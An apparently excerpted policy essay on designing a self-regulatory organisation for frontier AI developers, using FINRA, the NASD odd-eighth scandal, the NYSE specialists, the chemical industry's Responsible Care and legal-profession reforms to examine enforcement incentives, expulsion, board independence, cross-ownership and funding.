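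An SRO can also make customers less likely to discipline its members themselves. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties that a bad reputation would have brought, which benefits members and harms customers. A company buying an AI system might similarly stop asking for the developer's test results once an industry body had approved the model.

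### Would developers want their rivals punished?

Thomas is optimistic because rules burden some developers more than others. He argues that for any rule, at least one developer will benefit when the SRO enforces it. Competition gives developers another reason to want enforcement. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead, and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release. A developer that would accept a delay if its rivals did the same has a strong interest in catching a rival that cheats, and it employs people who can recognise a skipped test.

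But one developer that would benefit from punishing a rival can't carry a board vote alone, and each member's losses from its own punishments largely offset its gains from its rivals'. Suppose an SRO has twelve members, each breaks a rule once over several years, and each punishment moves $1 billion of business to the other eleven, split evenly. Each developer gains about $91 million from each rival's case, for a total of $1 billion, and loses $1 billion when it is punished itself. If some customers give up on AI products instead of switching, the members lose as a group. Only a developer that expects to break fewer rules than its rivals can expect to come out ahead.

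Companies that judge one another year after year can also go easy on one another without agreeing to do so. A developer that votes to suspend a rival's model has to expect the rival to do the same when the developer's own model is in trouble. Such leniency is easier to sustain among a dozen companies than among FINRA's 3,000 member firms, because each company can remember how the others voted. Precedent also encourages leniency. A developer that thinks its rival is guilty may still favour a narrow reading of the rule, because the same reading will apply to its own next release.

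Under Thomas's argument, the wrong rules could also be enforced. Developers will press hardest for the rules that burden their rivals most, which may not be the rules that prevent the most harm. They might not press at all for a rule that delays every frontier model by the same amount.

Shared reputation gives members a better reason to be strict with one another. In a paper on reforming FINRA, the Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, relays the argument that misconduct by a few members damages the whole profession, while only those few profit. Self-regulation could therefore work as well as outside regulation, provided the offenders do not control it. The law review article *Wall Street as Community of Fate* bases a proposal for banks on a similar idea. One of its models is nuclear power, where operators expect to suffer together after an accident.

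Shared reputation would matter in AI if the public blamed the whole industry for one developer's accident. The public might well do so after a large disaster, but after a smaller accident, a developer that advertises itself as the safe choice could win the offender's customers. Members who expect to share the blame have a good reason to prevent violations, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that the SRO fails to prevent. The condition that offenders must not control the regulator is also harder to meet in AI, where one offender could be a twelfth of the membership.

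Members have fewer reasons to hold back against newcomers, who have no vote to retaliate with. The Heritage Foundation warns that self-regulation entangled with government often disguises barriers that protect established firms. Thomas thinks this risk is smaller in AI because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. This is a fair point about fees and paperwork but less convincing about delay, because a newcomer with one model and impatient investors may not survive a wait that an established developer can fund by selling its older models.

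Rivalry therefore gives a developer a good reason to report its competitors but a much weaker one to vote for punishing them. An AI SRO could let developers file complaints against one another and leave the decisions to people who don't work for any developer.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the SRO represents the interests of members and the government those of customers, but no one represents third parties. Yet the dangers Thomas wants an AI SRO to target, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developer responsible. These people can't offer a success fee for honesty or take their business elsewhere. The developer's customers may want the new model a month early as much as the developer does. A government that listened mainly to those customers would ask for too little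 enforcement, and an SRO that did just enough to keep that government from stepping in would also be too lax.

The threat also depends on the government wanting more enforcement than the SRO would choose by itself. If the government wants less, the SRO can ignore it. Trump's dismissive remarks about AI warnings suggest that developers may have little to fear from the current administration.

DeMarzo and colleagues also assume that an investigation establishes the facts. An examiner can find out what an investment earned by checking the accounts, but could run every available test on an AI model and still not know whether it would help someone build a weapon. The developer might not know either. It is much easier to prove that a developer skipped a required test or reported a false result, so an SRO's penalties are more likely to deter those breaches than to deter bad judgements about risk.

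Thomas points out that developers will discount their legal liability for a catastrophe because they could never pay for the damage. This is a serious objection to relying on lawsuits after the harm, but it doesn't rule out fines. The deterrence condition compares the penalty with the company's gain, not with the harm. A developer that could never compensate the victims of a pandemic might still be able to pay $1.1 billion for skipping a test, as long as the regulator catches the violation before anyone is hurt.

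A developer might believe that a few months' lead would decide which company dominates the industry, and value that lead at more than everything it owns. No fine it could pay would then deter the release, so somebody would need the legal power to stop it, and SAFA, as reported, would lack that power.

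## The power to admit and expel

A member of a voluntary body can resign, so it will never accept a penalty that costs more than resigning would. If C is the cost of being outside the body, the penalty F in the condition p × F > G can be no larger than C, even if the rulebook allows more. If leaving SAFA would cost a developer $50 million in lost customers (an invented figure) and the chance of punishment is one in four, SAFA could deter only breaches worth less than $12.5 million. Anthropic could gain about $277 million by skipping a 30-day wait. A law that makes membership compulsory raises C to the value of the whole business.

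### Membership as a licence to trade

A US firm that deals in securities with the public must register with the SEC, unless it does all its business within one state. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, that registration does not take effect until the firm joins a registered securities association, or an exchange if it trades only there. For nearly every brokerage, that association is FINRA, so a firm that resigned to avoid a fine would have to stop trading.

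FINRA can examine a firm before it has any customers. Under FINRA's *1013. New Member Application and Interview*, an applicant submits a detailed business plan, an assessment report and fingerprint cards for certain staff, and FINRA interviews the applicant. Under *1014. Department Decision*, FINRA then decides whether the application is accurate, whether the firm and its people hold the licences they need, and whether they can obey securities law. It also looks at the firm's business relationships, premises and communications systems. Some marks on an applicant's record create a presumption that FINRA should refuse the application.

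The U.S. Code requires FINRA's rules to let any registered broker or dealer join, subject to listed exceptions, so FINRA can't turn a firm away merely because existing members don't want to compete with it.

A firm that FINRA expels has to close, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC has had a chance to review the case. FINRA also bars individuals, because otherwise the brokers at a small firm could close it and start again elsewhere. No member may employ a barred person, even as a clerk. Almost every brokerage is a member, so a bar ends a career in the business, though the person may still find work in a related trade such as selling insurance.

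### A code that expelled nobody

American chemical manufacturers tried to discipline one another with much less at stake. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The manufacturers' trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours.

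The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could use less office paper to satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a persistent offender but had never done so.

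King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then measured how far the total was above or below the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

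Relative to their branches of the industry, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than their evidence that it slowed improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the code had not caused.

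Companies chose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. A company that expected trouble reducing its pollution might have joined to get help, and its pollution would then look like the programme's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on factors that make a company more likely to join but should not directly affect the plant under study. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but it would not by itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana any cleaner.

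They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back nearly four years. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. Even so, two teams using different methods failed to find the reduction the programme had promised.

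### Why a free badge attracts the wrong members

Adverse selection is part of the explanation. Suppose neighbours, customers and regulators can see whether a company has joined a code but not how careful it is. Joining then gives every member the same good name. A careful company gains little from this because its record is already decent, while a careless one gains some protection from lawsuits and inspectors. If nobody checks, that protection costs the careless company only its membership dues. Enforcement reverses the incentive, because the careless company must then pay for a clean-up or risk expulsion, while the careful company has already done most of the work.

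King and Lenox found this pattern for 1990. Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their sector or if their sector was dirtier. Large companies and those with well-known names also joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully. They also found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

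Responsible Care's one apparent success was in reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A second method put the figure at only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It makes sense that a code without sanctions would do better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people, so managers have more reason to follow good advice on preventing accidents.

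### What outside checks added

By 2002 the association itself wanted a stricter programme. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care, wrote in Quality Digest that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Government rules had also caught up, so the share of the programme that went beyond them fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002. After a heated debate, the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005.

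Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

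Andrew King has been more positive about the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites research that found members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can't show what certification achieved.

The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that certifiers checked management systems. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash describes the association's earlier, voluntary version of these checks, in which reviewers confirmed that a company had a plan for transport accidents but not that the plan worked. An AI auditor who confirms that a developer has a safety framework without testing the model would repeat this mistake.

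Nash also describes a neighbouring association that did expel companies, the National Association of Chemical Distributors. It suspended several members for missing a 1992 deadline to report on their own practices, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker, and nine more for refusing on-site inspections.

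The distributors' association had no more legal power than the manufacturers' one. But its members depended on chemical manufacturers for supplies, and Responsible Care required those manufacturers to audit their distributors. Distributors wanted one inspection that every manufacturer would accept, so a company outside the scheme risked losing business. Nash had no data on whether the distributors' code made anyone safer, so the case shows only that a private body can get companies to submit to inspection if their trading partners care about the result.

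### How AI companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

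These scores measure published evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it would get no credit. This matters most for the security of model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need in order to copy a model. The average score there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good reasons not to describe their defences, and some largely did not develop models. But for each question on weight security, at least one company was able to answer publicly, which makes the others' silence harder to excuse.

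All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every danger named in the commitments. Companies seem to have been most willing to keep the promises that helped them sell their products. Promises can also lapse, as Anthropic's safety guarantee did, even though the company scored 80%.

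The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else, but this is weak evidence that AI lacks the chemical industry's problem with adverse selection. The members are mostly the largest developers, which publish more about their models, and the Forum itself produces reports to help members meet such commitments. Their scores are therefore little guide to who would join a body that inspected its members.

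### Could a body expel a leading developer?

When FINRA expels a small brokerage, its customers can choose among thousands of others. If an AI body expelled a developer with hundreds of millions of users, and the law then forced it to stop operating, the remaining developers might not have enough computing power to serve them all. Businesses that had built software around the developer's models would have to rebuild and retest it. People would immediately blame the body's board for this disruption, but they might never see the disaster it had prevented. A large developer would know this and could reasonably doubt that the board would expel it. The same rule would be harder on newcomers, because expelling a small developer would cause less disruption and the threat would be more believable.

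Expulsion from a voluntary body has almost the opposite defect, because it is too light a penalty. A developer expelled from SAFA would keep its models, staff and customers, and SAFA would lose any right it had to inspect the developer.

A threat to sanction a single model is more believable than a threat to expel its developer. Even a leading developer can withdraw a product, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Delaying the next model is easier still, since nobody depends on it yet. Requiring extra tests also produces information about the developer that caused concern. The body could set these sanctions in proportion to the breach, which it can't do with expulsion.

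Without a statute, however, rival companies that agree to delay one another's products risk breaking antitrust law. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that private bodies could impose meaningful sanctions through membership, certification and access to markets, but it treats antitrust as the main limit on private AI governance. SAFA has no antitrust exemption, so the most useful sanction it could impose is also one of the most legally risky.

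Thomas proposes the loss of government contracts as a stopgap penalty until Congress acts, which avoids part of this problem because the buyer imposes it. The threat would matter less to a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and it would be hard to carry out against the company with the best model for defending government networks. It would be stronger if large private customers, such as banks and hospitals, each decided to buy only certified models. A developer would then face the same pressure as the chemical distributors, and that pressure would come from the buyers' separate decisions rather than an agreement among its rivals.

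### Who draws the membership line

If the members of a compulsory body set the threshold for membership, they could abuse it by setting it low enough to burden small companies with expensive tests, or high enough to deny newcomers a vote while writing standards that customers expect every company to meet. Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold, and would also include startups that are developing new frontier models so that someone represents their interests. The supervisor could also designate a company individually if it had clearly organized itself to stay below the threshold.

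The choice of measure also affects which companies are covered. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of computing power for each model, while Anthropic has proposed one that combines financial tests of the company. A financial test exempts a poor startup, but it could also miss a small company with a dangerous model. A computing threshold covers that company only if the model took a great deal of computing to train.

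Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer directly to Thomas's supervisor and take no part in the SRO. This would protect them from rules written by competitors that sell access to closed models, but leave them without a vote on the SRO's tests, which may influence the supervisor's. They would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened the model's safeguards. If a model failed its tests, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another attempt. A large cloud company could afford this more easily than a university or a startup.

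A voluntary body raises a different concern, because its founders choose who else can join. SAFA reportedly plans to leave out Meta and many open-model developers at first, which may be a sensible way to start small. But if customers came to treat SAFA's approval as a mark of safety, the excluded companies would lose sales to SAFA's members. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that self-regulation can let companies damage rivals "they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace", often out of public sight. He did not want antitrust law to block well-meant schemes, and he thought clear and fair procedures could help prevent abuse. An AI statute could adopt the simplest of these procedures from securities law by giving every developer that meets published conditions a right to join, and a right to appeal to the supervisor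 if the body refuses.

### Licences for safety officers

Thomas also proposes that each developer designate safety officers, which could make up for the weakness of expulsion. The officers would form a committee across companies with direct access to the SRO's board, modelled on one in the electricity industry. The SRO could also require a licence for anyone who signs off on a model's safety tests. Thomas hopes the licence would make holders personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer.

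Taking away an officer's licence would punish the officer without cutting off any users, so a board could do it much more readily than expel the company. The licence might also help an officer resist pressure before anything went wrong. An officer whose manager wanted a signature on an unfinished test could reply that signing would end their career, and a replacement who also needed a licence would face the same risk.

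The officer could become a convenient person to blame. A chief executive who sets an impossible release date may never sign a test report, and losing one officer does little harm to a large developer. Officers would also have only about a dozen possible employers in the field, which gives them reason to avoid a reputation for reporting their bosses. A bar would penalize the right people only if the SRO could also impose it on the executive who overruled the officer, and if the developer could not release the model without a licensed person's signature.

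## Who sits on the board

A board can delay a model or bar a safety officer only if enough directors vote to do so. In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had plenty of power over its members but seldom used it against the dealers who dominated its board and committees. The scandal that followed is the main reason outsiders hold so many seats at FINRA today.

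### How dealers ran their own regulator

The NASD regulated brokerages and owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers there, known as market makers, posted a bid price at which they would buy a share and a higher ask price at which they would sell it. They earned the difference, called the spread.

A 1996 SEC report described how much influence these dealers had. The by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. Below the board, district committees of members decided who could join and whether staff could bring a case. They also heard the cases and approved any settlements. A market maker on one of these committees could help block a charge against another market maker, or delay the application of a firm that wanted to compete with them both.

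It took two finance professors to expose what the dealers were doing. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them, including Apple, almost never used odd eighths. They would quote $20¼ or $20½, but not $20⅛ or $20⅜, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sold them at the bid would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

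Many dealers competed in each stock, so one of them should have tried to win business by improving the price by an eighth. Christie and Schultz tested other explanations, such as how heavily a stock traded, and none accounted for the pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994) reported that when an odd-eighth price did appear, it typically disappeared in less than two minutes. The professors acknowledged that they had no conclusive proof of collusion, and the NASD's chief operating officer called their study "slanderous". But *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that within days of the first news stories, dealers in Microsoft, Apple and a few other large stocks switched to odd eighths at almost the same time, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

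SEC staff went through thousands of hours of recorded phone calls and found that traders who broke the custom sometimes received harassing calls or had other dealers refuse to trade with them. On Instinet, an anonymous system whose prices the general public could not see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an express agreement among all the dealers.

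Economists have disagreed about what the custom cost investors. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) studied 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges and found that spreads fell most where dealers had avoided odd eighths. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) examined 1,044 moves and attributed Barclay's result to a few thinly traded stocks. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers. The NASD had once hired Benston to review the original research, and a journal rejected his paper. But even if Benston is right about the cost, the NASD had good reason to investigate.

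The NASD had known about the custom since 1990. At a Trading Committee meeting that June, attended by market surveillance staff, members said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls asking why. The committee decided that this was an "internal" matter for a trade association. In 1992 a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memo to the NASD's management and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but nobody opened an investigation.

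The NASD was much stricter with the dealers' competitors. Market makers disliked some smaller firms' heavy use of a system that automatically filled small orders at a market maker's posted price. The NASD listed a phone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and ran special examinations of these firms. Its New York committee sometimes delayed applicants who looked likely to trade in the same way. In 1994 these firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers were refusing to honour their posted prices. An NASD committee excluded most of the complaints, using criteria that conflicted with the rule on honouring posted prices. That year the NASD brought two formal cases against the larger firms over such refusals. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13.

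### The reforms of 1996

The NASD's board had appointed its own inquiry in November 1994 under Warren Rudman, a former senator, but told it to leave out what the SEC was investigating. The NASD's *Rudman Committee Releases Summary Of Conclusions And Recommendations* (1995) reported no support for the claim that market makers controlled the organisation. Even so, the committee recommended separate boards for Nasdaq and for the regulation of brokers, each with half its seats held by public representatives, under a parent board with a public majority. The nominating committees would have equal numbers of members and outsiders. The SEC had subpoenaed the dealers' recordings, and the following year it found that market makers had exerted undue influence on both rules and discipline. An inquiry is likely to be too lenient if it can't examine the most serious allegations.

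The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD adopted most of Rudman's plan and agreed to go further. District committees lost their power to block charges, and professional hearing officers replaced members as chairs of disciplinary hearings. Staff gained independence in disciplinary matters, and internal auditors could report directly to the board. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to staff and surveillance, including an electronic record that could reconstruct every order from start to finish.

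The new board deserves only part of the credit for the improvements. Dealers in the best-known stocks narrowed their spreads in 1994 because of bad publicity, and the NASD brought more cases in 1995 because of the SEC, both before the public majority arrived in 1996. New SEC rules then made dealers show the public their customers' better prices from January 1997. Even after that, Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence of anticompetitive practices, and dealers used odd price steps more often when they could post prices anonymously. Taking the veto over charges away from members probably helped more than adding new directors, because staff could now pursue cases that dealers wanted to ignore.

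### The New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange had a similar problem with its specialists, the firms that managed trading in particular stocks on its floor. Specialists had to let customers' orders trade with each other when possible, but could make money by stepping between those orders or trading ahead of them. The SEC (2005), announcing a settlement with the exchange, put the harm to customers from 1999 to 2003 at more than $158 million. The exchange's surveillance caught only a small fraction of the violations. Staff routinely ignored many of its alerts, and the exchange often imposed trivial penalties or none. Its internal auditors had warned that the surveillance was inadequate.

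The SEC had already found in 1999 that the exchange failed for several years to stop illegal trading schemes by another group of members, its independent floor brokers.

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange disclosed that it owed its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, about $140 million in accumulated pay and benefits. The directors who approved the pay included executives of firms that the exchange regulated. Grasso resigned that September, and a state lawsuit to recover part of the money failed in 2008. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing (2003), the committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, noted that many critics thought specialists and member firms dominated the exchange's board. An executive who depends on regulated firms for a raise has a reason not to upset them.

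The New York Stock Exchange replaced its board with outside directors at the end of 2003. When it became part of a public company in 2006, it put its regulatory arm in a separate unit. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (2006) relied on an explicit agreement by the parent company and its subsidiaries to fund that unit adequately. In July 2007 the exchange's regulation of member firms merged with the NASD to form FINRA.

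The separation came too late to have ended the specialist scandal. The SEC had settled in 2004 with all seven firms responsible, and the exchange had agreed to change its electronic systems to prevent specialists from trading ahead. Specialists also lost much of the position they had abused as trading became electronic.

### What a majority of outsiders can do

FINRA inherited the NASD's public majority, but the margin is small. Its first board had eleven public governors, ten industry governors and two chief executives, according to the SEC (2008). PIABA later counted thirteen public governors and Thomas counts twelve, but FINRA now lists eleven. If all ten industry governors vote together, they need only two others to win a vote of the full board.

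Some public governors have also worked in the industry. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, as well as former regulators and the general counsel of a teachers' pension fund. Former insiders may spot a bad excuse faster than anyone else, but if enough of them still see things as their old colleagues do, the public majority is only nominal. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator calls a similar concern "composition drift".

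FINRA's rules do little to keep people with industry ties out of public seats. FINRA's *Article I Definitions* counts someone as an industry governor if they worked for a broker or dealer in the past year. A brokerage executive can therefore qualify for a public seat a little over a year after leaving, unless some other "material business relationship" remains. PIABA points out that the by-laws don't define that phrase. Independent directors of brokerages also fall outside the industry category. The NASD once counted them as public members, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged with industry.

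PIABA's most striking example is William Heyman, chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. The NASD first gave him an industry seat, then reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and made him a public governor in 2006, while he stayed at Travelers. He later chaired FINRA's board. PIABA's members are lawyers for investors and have their own reasons to want a tougher board, but no change in Heyman's job explained the new label.

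Industry governors also help choose the public ones. The nominating committee must have at least as many public governors as industry governors, but if the numbers are equal, one public governor who sides with the industry can decide who gets proposed. Under FINRA's *The Nominating Committee*, the committee also nominates members of the National Adjudicatory Council, which hears disciplinary appeals. When FINRA was formed, the Massachusetts securities regulator wanted investor groups to choose the public governors instead.

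Medicine offers a broader test, because every state has at least one medical board and the boards differ in design. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2010) compared boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organizationally independent of state government. Neither public oversight, which comes mainly from board members who aren't doctors, nor political control over the budget had any apparent effect.

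States that take discipline seriously may also hire more staff, so staffing may not have caused the whole difference. More discipline also isn't always better discipline. But the result fits what happened at the NASD, where staff and dealers had the useful information. An outsider who attends a few meetings a year can't vote to punish a violation that nobody has investigated. The finding on independence also somewhat supports Thomas's hope that a private board could resist political pressure. It isn't evidence about independence from the profession, since doctors held most of the seats on these boards.

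### Separating the lobby from the regulator

Another safeguard is to stop one organisation from both promoting an industry and punishing it. In England and Wales, the Law Society used to both represent and discipline solicitors. David Clementi, who reviewed the system for the government, recommended in 2004 that professional bodies separate these roles. The Legal Services Act 2007 required them to do so, and created a Legal Services Board to oversee the regulators and an independent ombudsman for complaints about poor service. The solicitors' and barristers' regulators now have their own boards, with majorities of non-lawyers.

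At first, both regulators legally remained part of the associations they were meant to be independent of. In 2013 the Legal Services Board found that the barristers' association had improperly influenced its regulatory arm over a rule on when barristers must accept a case. Separation also didn't guarantee good supervision. In 2024 a review for the Legal Services Board criticised the solicitors' regulator for its handling of Axiom Ince, a law firm that had collapsed with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. The reforms changed the supervisor, the complaints system and the boards within a few years, so comparing discipline figures from before and after can't show what separation achieved.

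California made a similar change by law in 2018. The State Bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers, handed its professional sections to a new voluntary association. The same law stopped lawyers from electing members of the State Bar's board, although lawyers kept seven of the thirteen seats. Discipline did not become noticeably stronger. The state auditor reported in 2021 that the backlog of cases had grown since 2015 and that fewer cases ended in discipline. The State Bar charged Tom Girardi, a famous lawyer who had stolen from his clients, only after a federal judge had frozen his assets.

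Separation is still sensible because the people deciding a case don't also have to defend the profession's image or win it new business. The NASD treated wide spreads mainly as a threat to Nasdaq's competition with the New York Stock Exchange, when it should have treated them as a possible violation. An AI SRO that also lobbied for American developers could make the same mistake by treating a dangerous flaw in a leading model mainly as a competitive advantage for Chinese developers. But neither legal reform shows that separation alone increases enforcement.

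### Who could be an independent governor in AI?

If an AI body copied FINRA's definition of a public governor, an engineer could leave OpenAI and become one thirteen months later, and might still own OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, so the body would need to disqualify anyone who still owns shares in one, even if they left the company years ago.

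Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people able to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. Many outside researchers have also taken money from developers. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. A rule against anyone who has ever worked for a developer, owned its shares or taken its grants would exclude many of the people best able to question developers' claims. A more practical rule would require governors to sell their shares, give up current grants and wait perhaps three years after leaving a developer before joining the board.

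Thomas would widen the pool beyond AI researchers. He argues that independent governors need to understand AI, but that judgement, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight matter more than scientific fame. He imagines someone closer to an activist investor than to an eminent academic. Such a person would suit a board that leaves the testing to staff.

It also makes the governors more dependent on what staff tell them. Thomas wants full-time staff who report to the board, but he would also borrow employees from developers to help the technical committees draft rules. The NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, also drafted trading rules. An engineer who expects to return to Google in a year has a reason to keep a test easy for Google to pass, and an independent governor may not notice. The SRO's own staff should have the final say over each draft and be able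 to open a case without asking anyone from a developer.

### Developers that own parts of one another

Some developers have a financial interest in going easy on a rival because they own part of it. Court filings that became public in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Microsoft, which builds its own models, held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. In November, Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

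The loss on such a stake can exceed what a developer gains when a competitor is punished. In the earlier example of a twelve-member SRO, each rival gained about $91 million when a punishment cost one developer $1 billion of business. A rival that owned 14% of the punished developer would bear about $140 million of that loss, leaving it about $49 million worse off. It would then have a reason to vote for leniency even if it expected no favour in return.

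Thomas lists voting blocs based on cross-ownership among the dangers that independent governors should guard against. He would also have developers elect the industry governors, so that no single company can easily push through rules that favour it. But elections do less to dilute a company's influence when there are few voters. With a dozen members and ten industry seats, nearly every developer could have an employee on the board. Disclosing every stake would help, as would barring governors from any case involving a company their employer has invested in. In a field this small, it would be simpler to keep industry governors out of individual cases and let them vote only on general rules and the budget.

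### Who approves the independents?

Under Thomas's plan, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, and requiring both majorities would probably produce them. It would also prevent a hostile administration from filling the board with its allies.

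But the rule gives developers a veto over the people meant to outvote them. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their support. They could reject everyone known for being strict, so they would not need to insist on a friend of the industry. An independent governor who wanted a second term would also have to think about those votes while judging the developers' cases. Limiting independent governors to one long term would remove that pressure.

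Vacancies could do more damage. Suppose the board has twelve independents and ten industry governors, and the two sides can't agree on replacements for three independents whose terms have ended. The industry governors now outnumber the independents by ten to nine, and they can gain that majority just by rejecting candidates. The statute could prevent this by keeping departing independents in their seats until successors arrive, or by letting the nominating committee fill a seat alone after a deadline. The deadline seems better, because governors who stay until replaced have a reason to reject their own successors.

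The first independent board members matter most because they will help choose the next ones. Thomas would have Congress name them in the statute, or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. SAFA has neither a statute nor a supervisor, so its three founders will pick the outsiders meant to keep them in check unless they give the choice to someone else.

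## Who pays for the regulator

Even a strict board can inspect only as much as its budget allows. Critics of self-regulation often ask who supplies the money, but it matters just as much who can withhold it and who chooses the inspector. A company can pay for its own inspection without being able to cancel it or choose the inspector.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who can withhold or cut it | Who chooses the inspector |
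|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Mostly member firms, through fees | FINRA's board, under SEC oversight | FINRA |
| Public Oversight Board for US auditors, 1977–2002 | Audit firms, through dues | The firms' own association | The audit firm under review |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), since 2002 | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory levy | The SEC and Congress | The PCAOB |
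| Ordinary pollution audits in Gujarat, India | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Experimental pollution audits in Gujarat, 2009–2010 | A central pool that researchers raised | The researchers | The researchers, at random |

### FINRA's income

FINRA took in $1.66 billion of operating revenue in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60% came from regulatory fees, which mostly depend on a firm's revenue, its trading volume and how many brokers it employs. Charges for services such as qualification exams brought in 23%, and contract work, much of it for exchanges, brought in 17%. The total includes revenue from a subsidiary that runs a database of US securities trading, so it is larger than the $1.3 billion budget that Thomas cites.

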